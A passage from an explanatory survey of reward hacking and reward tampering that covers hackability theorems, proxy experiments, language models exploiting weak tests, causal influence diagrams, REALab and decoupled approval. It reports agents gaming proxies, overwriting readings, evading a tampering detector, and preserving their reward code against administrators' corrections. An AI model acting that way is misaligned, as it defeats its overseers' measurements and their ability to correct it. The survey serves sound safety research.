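Changing from π to π′ then raises the proxy but lowers the true return, as happens when the invented task server switches from its honest policy to its selective one.

Leaving something out of a reward does not always make it hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a combination that scores higher on the proxy is always worth at least as much to the owner, even if the lower-scoring one includes the kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much to the owner.

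The robot has only eight possible cleaning plans, but the condition is much stricter for stochastic policies, which choose each action with some probability. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies in a finite environment, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A timer that adds 50 ms to every program's reading meets this condition because the ranking stays the same. A proxy that changes the ranking even slightly, and still gives some policies different returns, does not.

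The proof depends on the fact that return is linear in visit counts:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a), summed over all states s and actions a

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. In an invented example, a server divides its time between one-second short tasks, two-second long tasks and idling. Users value a short task at 1 point and a long one at 2, but the proxy counts finished tasks. A policy that spends 40% of its time on short tasks, 40% on long ones and 20% idle finishes 60 tasks in 100 seconds, worth 80 points. Changing the shares to 50% short, 25% long and 25% idle raises the count to 62.5 but lowers the value to 75 points.

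Because the shares can vary continuously, a learner at the first policy can move a little in any direction. The count and the value rise fastest in different directions, so some small step raises the count and lowers the value. There is no such step only if the two directions are the same, and then the two rewards rank all policies alike.

Restricting the policies can remove the conflict. If the server must pick one activity and keep to it, only three policies remain. In 100 seconds, it can complete 100 short tasks worth 100 points in total, complete 50 long tasks worth the same total, or idle and earn nothing. The task count ranks short tasks above long ones, though users value the two policies equally. The same two rewards are now unhackable because the count never ranks a policy above one that users prefer.

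Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy of this kind, neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, exists for every finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. For example, suppose a server can only work on short tasks 0%, 50% or 100% of the time and idles otherwise. Every reward then either rises with the time spent working, falls with it or ranks all three policies equally, so a proxy cannot partly disagree with the true reward.

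The theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists for a finite set of policies, but the designer must still find it. The harsh result still applies if the designer considers only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only those that choose almost deterministically, because both sets allow small moves in every direction.

A similar problem affects agents that train in a simulator, as some autoscalers do. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a simulator exploitable if it and the real environment rank two policies in opposite orders. The return is not linear in the simulator's transition probabilities, so the original proof does not carry over. The new proof uses the slopes of the two returns instead. If, at some policy, one return rises in a direction in which the other falls, then the simulator is exploitable. On large sets of policies, this makes exploitation essentially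 unavoidable. On finite sets, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward do not guarantee a simulator that cannot be exploited.

### Why the true return rises before it falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same geometry to explain why training on a proxy often improves the true return at first and then reduces it. The visit counts of all policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction within it. The angle between two directions measures how much the rewards differ, and an angle of zero means they rank all policies identically.

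An optimiser that follows steepest ascent starts inside the polytope and moves in the proxy reward's direction. If the angle between this direction and the true reward's is less than 90°, the true return also rises. When the optimiser reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true return.

The invented server follows this pattern if users value a long task at 3 points and the server starts by dividing its time equally. At first, replacing idle time with short tasks increases the number of finished tasks fastest. Once no idle time is left, the server can raise the count only by replacing long tasks with short ones.

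| Stage | Short | Long | Idle | Tasks per second | Value per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| No idle time left | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| Short tasks only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping before the fall. The designer supplies θ, an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops at the first policy where

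(J₂(next policy) − J₂(current policy)) / distance < ‖R₂‖ sin θ

The distance is between the two policies' visit counts, and ‖R₂‖ is the largest possible proxy gain per unit of distance. The gain per unit of distance drops below the threshold when the path bends more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's direction. From then on, at least one true reward that the designer has not ruled out would fall.

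For the server, ‖R₂‖ is 0.71 and the true angle is 49°, so the threshold is 0.53. The first stage gains 0.71 tasks per unit of distance and the second gains 0.35. The rule therefore stops the server when its idle time runs out, at the peak of 1.17. It does not reach the policy users would like best, working only on long tasks, which has a value of 1.5.

The guarantee depends on θ. A designer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 20° would get a threshold of 0.24, and training would run to the end. Too large a value can stop training too early. If users valued all tasks equally, the count would be the true objective, and stopping at the 49° threshold would give up 0.17 tasks per second. The designer also has to estimate visit counts, which Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge may take substantial resources and be noisy in large environments. If the optimiser doesn't follow the steepest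 route, the rule still prevents a fall but may stop at a worse point.

They tested these ideas in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated transitions, with randomly drawn rewards and proxies at varying distances from them. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often the same thing would happen with schedulers or coding agents. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

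### Correlation under a reference policy

The strict definition of hackability covers nearly every proxy a designer might use, as well as absurd ones such as the true reward with its sign reversed. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts instead from how people choose proxies. A designer imagines some ordinary behaviour and picks a measure that tracks the goal under it. The paper represents this behaviour by a reference policy, which for an autoscaler could be the rule-based controller already in use.

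They define a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true return than the reference policy.

This sets a lower bar for acceptable behaviour. If the invented server's initial policy is the reference, the task count is a valid proxy with a correlation of 0.65. The policy's value rises from 0.83 at the start of training to 1.00 at the end, so the final policy isn't hacking by this definition, even though training passed a better policy on the way. Neither definition covers exploits that leave quality unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports that an automatic change to a prompt raised a judging model's approval rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%.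 The new prompt had copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true return:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. χ² measures how much the new policy's visit frequencies differ from the reference policy's, and it grows quickly when the new policy spends time in situations the reference policy rarely visited.

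Suppose r is 0.8. If a policy stays close to the reference, with a χ² of 0.25, and raises the proxy by 0.4 standard deviations, its true return must rise by at least 0.125 standard deviations. If a policy instead spends half its time in a situation that took up 1% of the reference policy's time, its χ² is about 24, and the proxy must rise by almost three standard deviations before the formula guarantees any true gain.

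The theorem requires the reference policy to have some chance of visiting everything that the new policy visits. If the rule-based controller never switches a service off, the theorem can't use its logs to guarantee anything about an agent that does. The designer also needs to know r, which requires some measurement of the true reward under the reference policy. The theorem can confirm an improvement but doesn't guarantee that one is possible.

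The formula suggests subtracting a χ² penalty from the proxy. Developers of language models commonly penalise changes in the model's choice of actions instead. Laidlaw and colleagues use a simulated diabetes patient to show why that can fail over many steps. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the policy's actions, but it eventually takes the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range. They tested the χ² penalty in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better).

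| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

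Policies trained on the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy in every environment, and adding the penalty made them do better than it. The benefit varied a lot. In the pandemic simulation, the penalised policy closed only about a tenth of the gap between the reference policy and one trained on the true reward. These results use the best penalty strength tried, and a designer who couldn't measure the true reward would have no direct way to identify it.

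### The 2022 misspecification experiments

Three of those environments come from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), an early systematic study of how reward hacking changes with an agent's abilities. The study used a traffic simulator in which the agent controls a few cars among many human drivers, a simulated COVID-19 outbreak in which it sets the level of restrictions, a glucose simulator in which it gives insulin, and the Atari game Riverraid.

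"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" tests nine proxies of three types. A misweighted proxy includes the right considerations in the wrong proportions. An ontological proxy uses a different measure of the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A proxy with the wrong scope measures the right quantity over too small an area, such as speed only near a motorway junction. Rewards based on resource measurements have the same faults. Using CPU utilisation to stand for useful work is an ontological error, and a queueing penalty that covers only the front of the queue has too narrow a scope.

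Pan and colleagues varied the agent's capability mainly by changing the size of its neural network, over two to four orders of magnitude. In some environments they also varied the number of training steps, how finely the agent could adjust its actions, and how accurate its observations were. Larger networks usually earned more proxy reward, but the true reward fell in five of the nine cases: three traffic proxies, one COVID proxy and the glucose proxy.

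In four of the five, the fall came with a sudden change in behaviour at a certain network size. In one traffic task, the proxy replaced the true reward's measure of average commuting time with average speed. Smaller networks slowed the other traffic slightly so that the agent's car could merge onto the motorway, while larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway then moved faster, which raised the average speed, but the people in the stopped car never arrived. A developer extrapolating from the smaller networks would have had little warning of this change.

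The other ways of increasing capability had similar but less uniform effects. Finer control in the traffic task lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same. More COVID testing, which gave the agent better information, lowered the true reward slightly. Longer training on one Atari proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, first raised the true reward and then lowered it, though this proxy is not among the five failures.

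Two of the five failures depend on a debatable choice of true objective. In the COVID case, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Its true reward fell because that reward also included a political penalty for acting before the public saw signs of infection. In the glucose case, the true reward measured cost. The larger network reduced the patient's medical risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall. Laidlaw and colleagues later made health the true reward and put insulin cost in the proxy.

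The failures occurred even when the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated. Pan and colleagues compared the two rewards over 30 runs of each policy they checked, and usually found a strong positive correlation even after training. The correlation was negative only in the traffic task that used speed in place of commuting time.

Because the changes were sudden, they proposed an anomaly-detection task called Polynomaly. The detector receives a trusted policy whose performance is acceptable and must decide whether another policy is acceptable or problematic, without seeing its true reward. The benchmark has 74 policies from five traffic and COVID tasks, and one of the researchers labelled them by their true reward. The simple detectors they tried measure how differently the two policies act in the same situations.

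Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing gives 50%. The best score on any task was 88.9%, but every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. One detector averaged the differences over time and scored 45.2% on the COVID task. Another used the range of the differences and scored 88.1% on that task but 57.1% on a traffic task. These scores are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies.

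### Newer tests of capability

More recent experiments with language models do not show a single trend. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to write code. The proxy was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test program with three deliberate weaknesses, and a complete set of tests measured the true result. In their main results, the proxy pass rate rose to 0.86, but the true pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, a pattern similar to the server's on a smaller scale. The larger models also began to reason explicitly about the proxy and how to satisfy it.

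Other comparisons found that larger or stronger models hacked less. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained models on tasks that combine text and images, models hacked less when they were larger and when the reward was better designed. The lowest rate, for a 32-billion-parameter model with the better reward and clean data, was still 11.9%. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that stronger coding models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden test scores, though the gaps were not zero.

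One possible explanation is that a more capable model is better both at finding exploits and at earning reward honestly. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied small language models that hacked their reward, then switched to solving problems properly, and sometimes went back to hacking. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving them properly, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct found fewer correct solutions and still returned to hacking. A second test limited how many correct solutions per training step could influence the model. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 shortened the honest period before hacking returned.

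So a more capable model may hack less on a task it can now solve and more on one it still can't solve. But being able to solve a task honestly protects against an exploit only if the honest solution earns a comparable reward. In the traffic experiment, the agent that could merge successfully still scored higher by stopping its car.

Capability also includes what an agent can do in its environment. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that the number of aspects of quality grows with the square of the number of tools an agent has, while a single score controls only one combination of them. It predicts that the same model with more tools will do worse on the aspects the evaluator leaves out. A direct test would keep the model fixed, vary its tools and measure those aspects.

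Sudden changes may be easier to anticipate than the 2022 experiments suggested. *SimHack* (2026) forecasts when detectable hacking will begin by simulating the training process. Its forecasts tracked how the onset shifted with model size, the number of attempts per problem, learning rate and prompt order. It is more useful for comparing the risk of training set-ups than for reproducing every detail of a run.

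### From a possible exploit to an actual one

The theorems establish that the true reward and the proxy rank some policies in opposite orders, but not that a particular learner will move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition assumes nothing about the path training takes, and it treats a tiny reversal the same as a disastrous one. It also counts behaviours with a high true return and a low proxy return, which a learner trained on the proxy is unlikely to discover.

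Wahi distinguishes the policies a method can represent from those its search finds. An autoscaler that can only choose between four CPU targets cannot hide computation between timer interrupts. A model that writes code can, but only if its search comes across a program that does this. If one candidate program in 10,000 contains an exploit, a search that samples 20 candidates has a 0.2% chance of seeing it, and one that samples 10,000 has a 63% chance. Once the exploit appears and scores well, training or selection can make it common.

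Distance from the starting policy is an unreliable guide to this risk. Wahi notes that a method may move the policy far in directions where the evaluator remains accurate, or make a small change that favours an exploit already close to the starting point.

Two resource rewards described earlier, Reclaimer's formula and the penalty that covered only the front of the queue, fit this account. Both could be exploited, but neither trained agent showed signs of doing so. A longer training run or a different algorithm might still find the exploit.

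## How an agent can alter the reading or the reward itself

An agent that can write to the machine that scores it can raise its reward by changing the score. Whether it gains from doing so depends on what its actions can affect and how the designer has defined its objective, both of which causal influence diagrams show.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. Everitt and colleagues use squares for decision nodes, which the agent chooses; diamonds for utility nodes, which the agent should maximise; and circles for chance nodes, which are all other quantities. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses. Any other arrow means that the first node can directly affect the second. The arrows never form a loop, so a process with several steps needs a separate copy of each node for each step.

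For the background service that earns 1 − u, the diagram has these arrows:

- workload → action (the agent sees the queue before it chooses)
- workload → true usage
- action → true usage
- true usage → counter
- counter → reported reading
- reported reading → reward
- reward code → reward

The action is the decision node, the reward is the utility node, and the other five are chance nodes. With only these arrows, the agent's one way to raise its reward is through true usage. Two more arrows would let it tamper:

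- action → reported reading, if it can overwrite the file where the monitoring program stores its samples
- action → reward code, if it can edit the reward function

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define what it means for an agent to have an incentive to control a node X. Start with an optimal policy. Then suppose that X alone takes the value it would have had under some other action d, while everything else still follows from the optimal policy. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, this changes the expected reward:

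E[R with X as it would be under d | o] ≠ E[R | o]

Suppose an agent's reward is 1 minus its reported processor usage. The agent can run the service efficiently, with a true usage of 0.2, or run it wastefully at 0.9 and overwrite the reading with 0. Overwriting is optimal and earns a reward of 1. If only the reading changed to 0.2, its value under the efficient action, the reward would drop to 0.8, so the agent has an incentive to control the reading. If only the true usage dropped to 0.2, the reading would still be 0 and the reward would still be 1. Being able to overwrite the reading has therefore removed the agent's incentive to save processor time.

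Some questions about incentives can be answered from the diagram alone, without numbers. *Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram permits a control incentive on a node if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through that node to the utility. No arrow leads from the action to the workload, so the agent has no incentive to control the workload, although it would benefit from a lighter one. Room temperature does not affect the reward, so the agent also has no incentive to warm the server room, even if every good policy does so as a side effect. A path shows only that an incentive is possible. In the example above, true usage lies on such a path, but the agent gains nothing by controlling it.

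The paths also show whether an agent has an incentive to change a reading or to make it more informative. If every path from a node to the reward passes through one of the agent's later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence that node is to make it more informative. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives the example of a fitness tracker, where the incentives to influence the step count and the tracker's firmware are for information, and the incentive to influence physical activity is for direct control.

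The method doesn't compare the strength of different incentives, and it requires the designer to know the causal relationships. On a computer, these depend largely on permissions. A diagram without an arrow from the action to the reported reading is correct only if no bug, shared directory or forgotten password lets the agent write to the file that holds the reading.

### Tampering with the function and with its inputs

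An agent tampers with the reward function by changing the reward code (action → reward code → reward in the diagram). It tampers with the function's input by changing the reported reading (action → reported reading → reward) or an earlier part of the measurement chain, such as the counter.

Everitt and colleagues define function tampering by comparing the implemented reward function with the intended one. The user expects the two to match under certain conditions, such as that the agent leaves the source code alone and doesn't interfere with updates. An agent that breaks one of these conditions is tampering. For example, an agent that blocks administrators from making a planned correction to the reward code has tampered with the function, even if it never edited the code itself.

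Some coding agents have replaced the timer in a speed test, which is tampering with an input to the reward. A program that computes between timer interrupts acts only on its true usage, without directly altering the reading or the reward.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) is an early formal treatment of input tampering. It describes an imagined device, the delusion box, that sits between an agent and the rest of its environment. At each step, the agent takes an ordinary action and also sends the box a program, which can replace the environment's output before the agent receives it. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged.

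They considered four idealised agents with unlimited computing power. The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it programs the box to output the maximum reward of 1 forever. If r̄ is the average reward it expects without the box, and P is its estimate of the probability that the box exists, it starts using the box no later than when

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that expects 0.8 from honest work will use the box by the time it is 83% sure the box exists. A goal-seeking agent also uses the box if it can fake the observations that mark success sooner than it can produce them honestly. An agent that earns utility by predicting its observations uses the box to make them trivially predictable. Only a knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the box, because the box would cut it off from new information.

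Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. The reinforcement-learning agent can give itself a reward of 1 for as long as its program runs, so only a change to that program can lower its reward. These are mostly informal arguments about ideal agents, and they do not show how a trained scheduler would behave.

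### Judging future outcomes by the current reward function

One remedy for function tampering, which Everitt and colleagues trace to work by Schmidhuber in 2007, changes the reward function that the agent uses for planning. A standard agent adds up the rewards that each future step's function will give. The modified agent, at step k, scores every predicted future state with the function it has now:

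standard: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

current-function: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Sₜ is the state at step t, and Θₜ is the reward code in place at that step. Suppose the agent can either run the service at 0.2 for ten steps, or replace the reward code with the constant 1 and run the service at 0.9. The standard agent expects a total reward of 8 from the honest plan and 10 from tampering. The modified agent scores the honest plan at 8 and tampering at 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1, because it scores future steps with the original code.

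The agent always plans with the latest reward code, so it may later undo its own work if someone changes that code. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. In one, the agent predicts that its later actions will serve whatever reward function is then in place, so it has a reason to preserve the current function, even against its designers. Suppose administrators planned to add a penalty for failed requests. This agent could predict that the change would lead it to spend more processor time, which the current code scores as worse, and try to block the update.

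The other version plans as if all its future actions will serve the current reward function. It has no reason to cause or prevent changes to the code, so administrators can correct it. For the same reason, it doesn't protect the code from accidental damage or prepare for a correction it could have foreseen.

Everitt and colleagues show the difference in a small grid where an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The reward code wrongly favours rocks at first, but visiting the user's square corrects it. Stepping on either of two other squares switches the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. An optimal standard agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. The version that preserves its code avoids the user and collects rocks, while the version that ignores future changes doesn't avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

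Both versions require that the reward code affect the world only through the agent's actions. This condition fails if, for example, other programs read the code to decide whether to cooperate with the agent, because the agent then has a reason to change the code they read. The score must also depend on the state of the world, not on the future reward code. The code-preserving version further requires that the code carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter the code to learn from the user's reaction.

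This remedy doesn't prevent input tampering. The calculation above scored true usage, but a real reward function may receive only the reported reading. If the agent plans to overwrite that reading with 0, the current function gives the plan a perfect score.

### Learning the intended reward

Another group of remedies lets the agent anticipate corrections without giving it an incentive to resist them. A direct-learning agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. Falsifying that evidence would make the agent worse at learning what it should maximise. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, this agent visits the user as soon as possible, provided it knows the user's correction is trustworthy.

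The agent may also seek information by harmful means, such as forcefully interrogating the user. The designer must specify how corrections relate to the user's intentions, and the agent can't check the specification because it never observes the intended reward. If the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

A counterfactual agent instead maximises the reward function it predicts would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. Making this prediction requires a causal model. For the background service, the safe policy might use default settings and accept all updates. The agent may ignore a correction that its own behaviour made necessary. For example, if it starts dropping requests and the administrators respond with a penalty, it may reason that the default settings would have dropped none, so the penalty would never have existed.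 Both kinds of agent can require a lot of computation.

### Basing reward on beliefs about the true state

One of the two remedies that Everitt and colleagues offer for input tampering is a history-based reward function. It takes as input every action and observation so far, so it could stop giving reward once the agent has overwritten the monitoring file. They argue that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed rule reliably performs the task, because the function can be written to reward the agent only if it has followed that rule. But a designer who knew the rule could program it directly. A practical version would have to detect completed work and forms of tampering that the designer had not listed.

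The other remedy, which Hibbard proposed in 2012, bases the reward on the agent's belief about the true state. Many planning agents keep an internal summary of what they have seen and done, which they use to predict what comes next. Because the summary includes the agent's own actions, an agent that has just overwritten the file with 0 can still believe that the processor is 90% busy. Its reward is then 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

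A reward function that takes the agent's belief as input depends on how the predictive model encodes that belief. One version of the model might encode 90% confidence that the processor is busy as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version might encode it as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that accounts for such changes may try to preserve its predictive model, just as the code-preserving agent protects its reward function. An agent that ignores them has no such incentive, provided the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

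The belief must also track what the designer cares about. An agent trained to predict future readings has no reason to represent true CPU usage if no future reading will reveal it. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that the approach needs an accurate model of the environment, but argues that an agent without one will fail in much simpler ways, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. This argument seems too broad for resource measurements, because a scheduler could predict queues and response times very well and still be wrong about processor usage that no counter records.

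Designers can combine a belief-based reward with the planner that ignores future changes to its code. Under the assumptions above, Everitt and colleagues find that the resulting agent has no incentive to tamper in either way. Designers would still have to write a good reward function, and Everitt and colleagues left experiments for later work.

### The tomato-watering gridworld

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained agents in a world that gave them a simple way to tamper with their inputs. An agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered, while a hidden performance score counts how many actually are.

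One square holds a bucket. While the agent stands there, the bucket covers its head and every tomato looks watered. Moving to that square raises the reward by changing what the agent observes, without changing the plants.

The researchers trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each of 20 runs and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to alter their observations, earning high reward but low hidden scores. The agents could learn this without recognising the deception, because they only needed to find that standing on one square gave high reward.

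The test could be called unfair, because the agent has no information showing that the bucket isn't a clever sprinkler system. *AI Safety Gridworlds* accepts that the task looks impossible from the agent's side, but argues that real reward functions will have similar mistakes. It suggests letting agents learn about a state's reward from other states, so that they can compare sources and discard corrupted ones.

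### REALab: rewards stored in movable objects

In most simulated environments, the agent receives its reward through a channel that it cannot affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removes this protection. In its three-dimensional world, the distance between two blocks represents the reward, and the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. The system resets one block's position each time it writes a new value, so moving that block corrupts a single reading, while moving the other shifts every later reading too.

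The simulator records both the value the system wrote and the value the agent read, and the difference between them measures the corruption. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this measure can't distinguish deliberate tampering from accidental bumps, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline. They also point out that changing a reward function can produce the same observed reward as corrupting its output at every step, so the blocks can represent both forms of tampering.

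Some researchers expect tampering to be more likely when a single action can have large effects, when the feedback mechanism uses things the agent must handle for its task, and when the agent's actions can influence the feedback it learns from. A coding agent with command-line access to the machine that scores it would meet all three conditions if it were trained on those scores.

### Decoupled approval

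Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used REALab to test approval feedback, in which a supervisor rates how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. The agent maximises this approval one step at a time. In the decoupled version, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. The rating changes only the probability of the action the agent asked about.

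Suppose honest work has an approval of 1 and tampering has an approval of 0, but tampering adds 10 to any rating given. If the agent learns from ratings of the action it carries out, tampering scores 10 and work scores 1. Now suppose the agent carries out each action half the time, but learns from ratings of a separately chosen action. Half the ratings of either action then include the extra 10, so work averages 1 + 5 = 6, tampering averages 0 + 5 = 5, and training favours work. The extra 5 is the same for both actions, so it cancels out of the expected update.

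The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to a rating whatever the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings, because an action might raise only its own ratings. In the example, if the agent tampers with probability p and this adds 10 only to questions about tampering, those questions average 10p, so training favours work only while p is below 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can still succeed if actions that raise their own ratings are rare enough. If tampering permanently replaced every rating with the same number, the agent could learn nothing more.

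In the task used to test the method, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point and can unlock a room with a large apple worth 10. An episode counts as tampering if the written and observed values ever differ by more than 10. Q-learning estimates the value of each action, while policy gradient adjusts the action probabilities directly.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
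| Standard, reward through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with a secure channel gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is a reasonable baseline for accidental contact. The decoupled policy-gradient agent had the same rate. Much of the improvement over the standard agent came from maximising approval one step at a time, even without decoupling. The agents that learned from approval of the action taken collected apples as intended and tampered when their route brought them next to a block, but they did not travel to the blocks to tamper. The figures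 average two training runs, and the standard agent's tampering rate varied by 20% across three runs.

The tampering detector caught every episode in which a separate standard agent tampered. But an agent trained with the detector's output as a penalty learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector. Uesato and colleagues suggest combining detection with a method that doesn't reward the tampering the detector misses.

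The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network trained on the true rewards, so its ratings were more reliable than a designer could usually expect. A CPU counter can measure only the action that ran, so to decouple a CPU reward, a designer would need a supervisor or a predictive model to rate the other action, or a separate machine to run it on.

### The objection that trained agents need not want reward

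In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that training with rewards does not generally produce agents that want reward. For example, a trainer might press a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, and these probably concerned rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns what the button does, it still has no reinforced tendency to seek button presses. It might even avoid pressing the button, because doing so could replace its interest in rubbish with an interest in the button.

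Turner responds to the common argument that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by saying that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training world, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected animals for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that pursue it as a goal. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner argues that their conditions don't hold for real-world agents, which cannot safely try everything.

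This objection is compatible with the causal diagrams. An incentive in a diagram is a property of the best policies for a stated objective, and Everitt and colleagues caution that a path in the diagram never proves that an agent has the incentive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) finds that a formal definition of intention shares graphical criteria with control incentives, but that definition also assumes a utility function and doesn't establish whether a trained network acts as if it had one.

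The learning algorithm also affects how often an agent tampers. In experiments by Uesato and colleagues, decoupled Q-learning tampered in 12% of episodes when it corrected for how often it sampled each action, and in 19% without that correction, even though the approval signal was the same. The researchers therefore analyse which way each update pushes the policy, without assuming that the agent has a goal.

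An agent can learn to tamper without wanting reward or having any concept of it, because training reinforces any action that happens to falsely raise the reading. A2C, one of the two algorithms that learned to use the bucket, is the kind of method Turner's essay addresses, one that adjusts a policy without predicting the consequences of its actions. Turner accepts that an agent that presses the button while exploring may learn to press it again, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict the effect of pressing it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about agents that have not yet tried tampering.

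Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. The tomato experiment doesn't test this choice, since watering plants also earned reward. The argument also applies less clearly to systems that choose what to do by searching for plans with high predicted reward. Turner's essay leaves open the case of language models, which may learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. Researchers have since measured reward-seeking in language models.

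For the background service, both accounts support denying the agent write access to the monitoring file during training. The diagram then has no arrow from the action to the reading, and the agent can't discover the overwrite by exploring. The accounts differ on what to expect if an administrator later grants that access. An agent that plans for the highest predicted reward would have a reason to overwrite the reading as soon as it could, while one that had learned only to run the service efficiently might never try unless further training reinforced overwriting.

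## What case collections record about CPU, memory and test scores

Much of the evidence of gaming and tampering outside controlled experiments comes from collections of anecdotes. A few of the anecdotes concern processor time, memory or test scores. The original accounts are short, and some details have changed in retelling.

### How researchers compiled the collections

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected first-hand accounts from people who work with evolutionary search. They asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and selected 32, drawn from the work of more than 50 researchers. Contributors whose anecdotes were selected became co-authors. Besides failures, the anecdotes include legitimate solutions that were better than anyone expected and results that resemble biology.

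Krakovna and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, maintain a list of specification gaming examples that combines earlier lists with cases other researchers send in. The list grew from 30 examples in April 2018 to about 60 in April 2020. A later, undated copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, and its most recent case is from 2021. Fourteen of the 62 entries cite Lehman and colleagues, so adding this list's total to theirs would count many cases twice.

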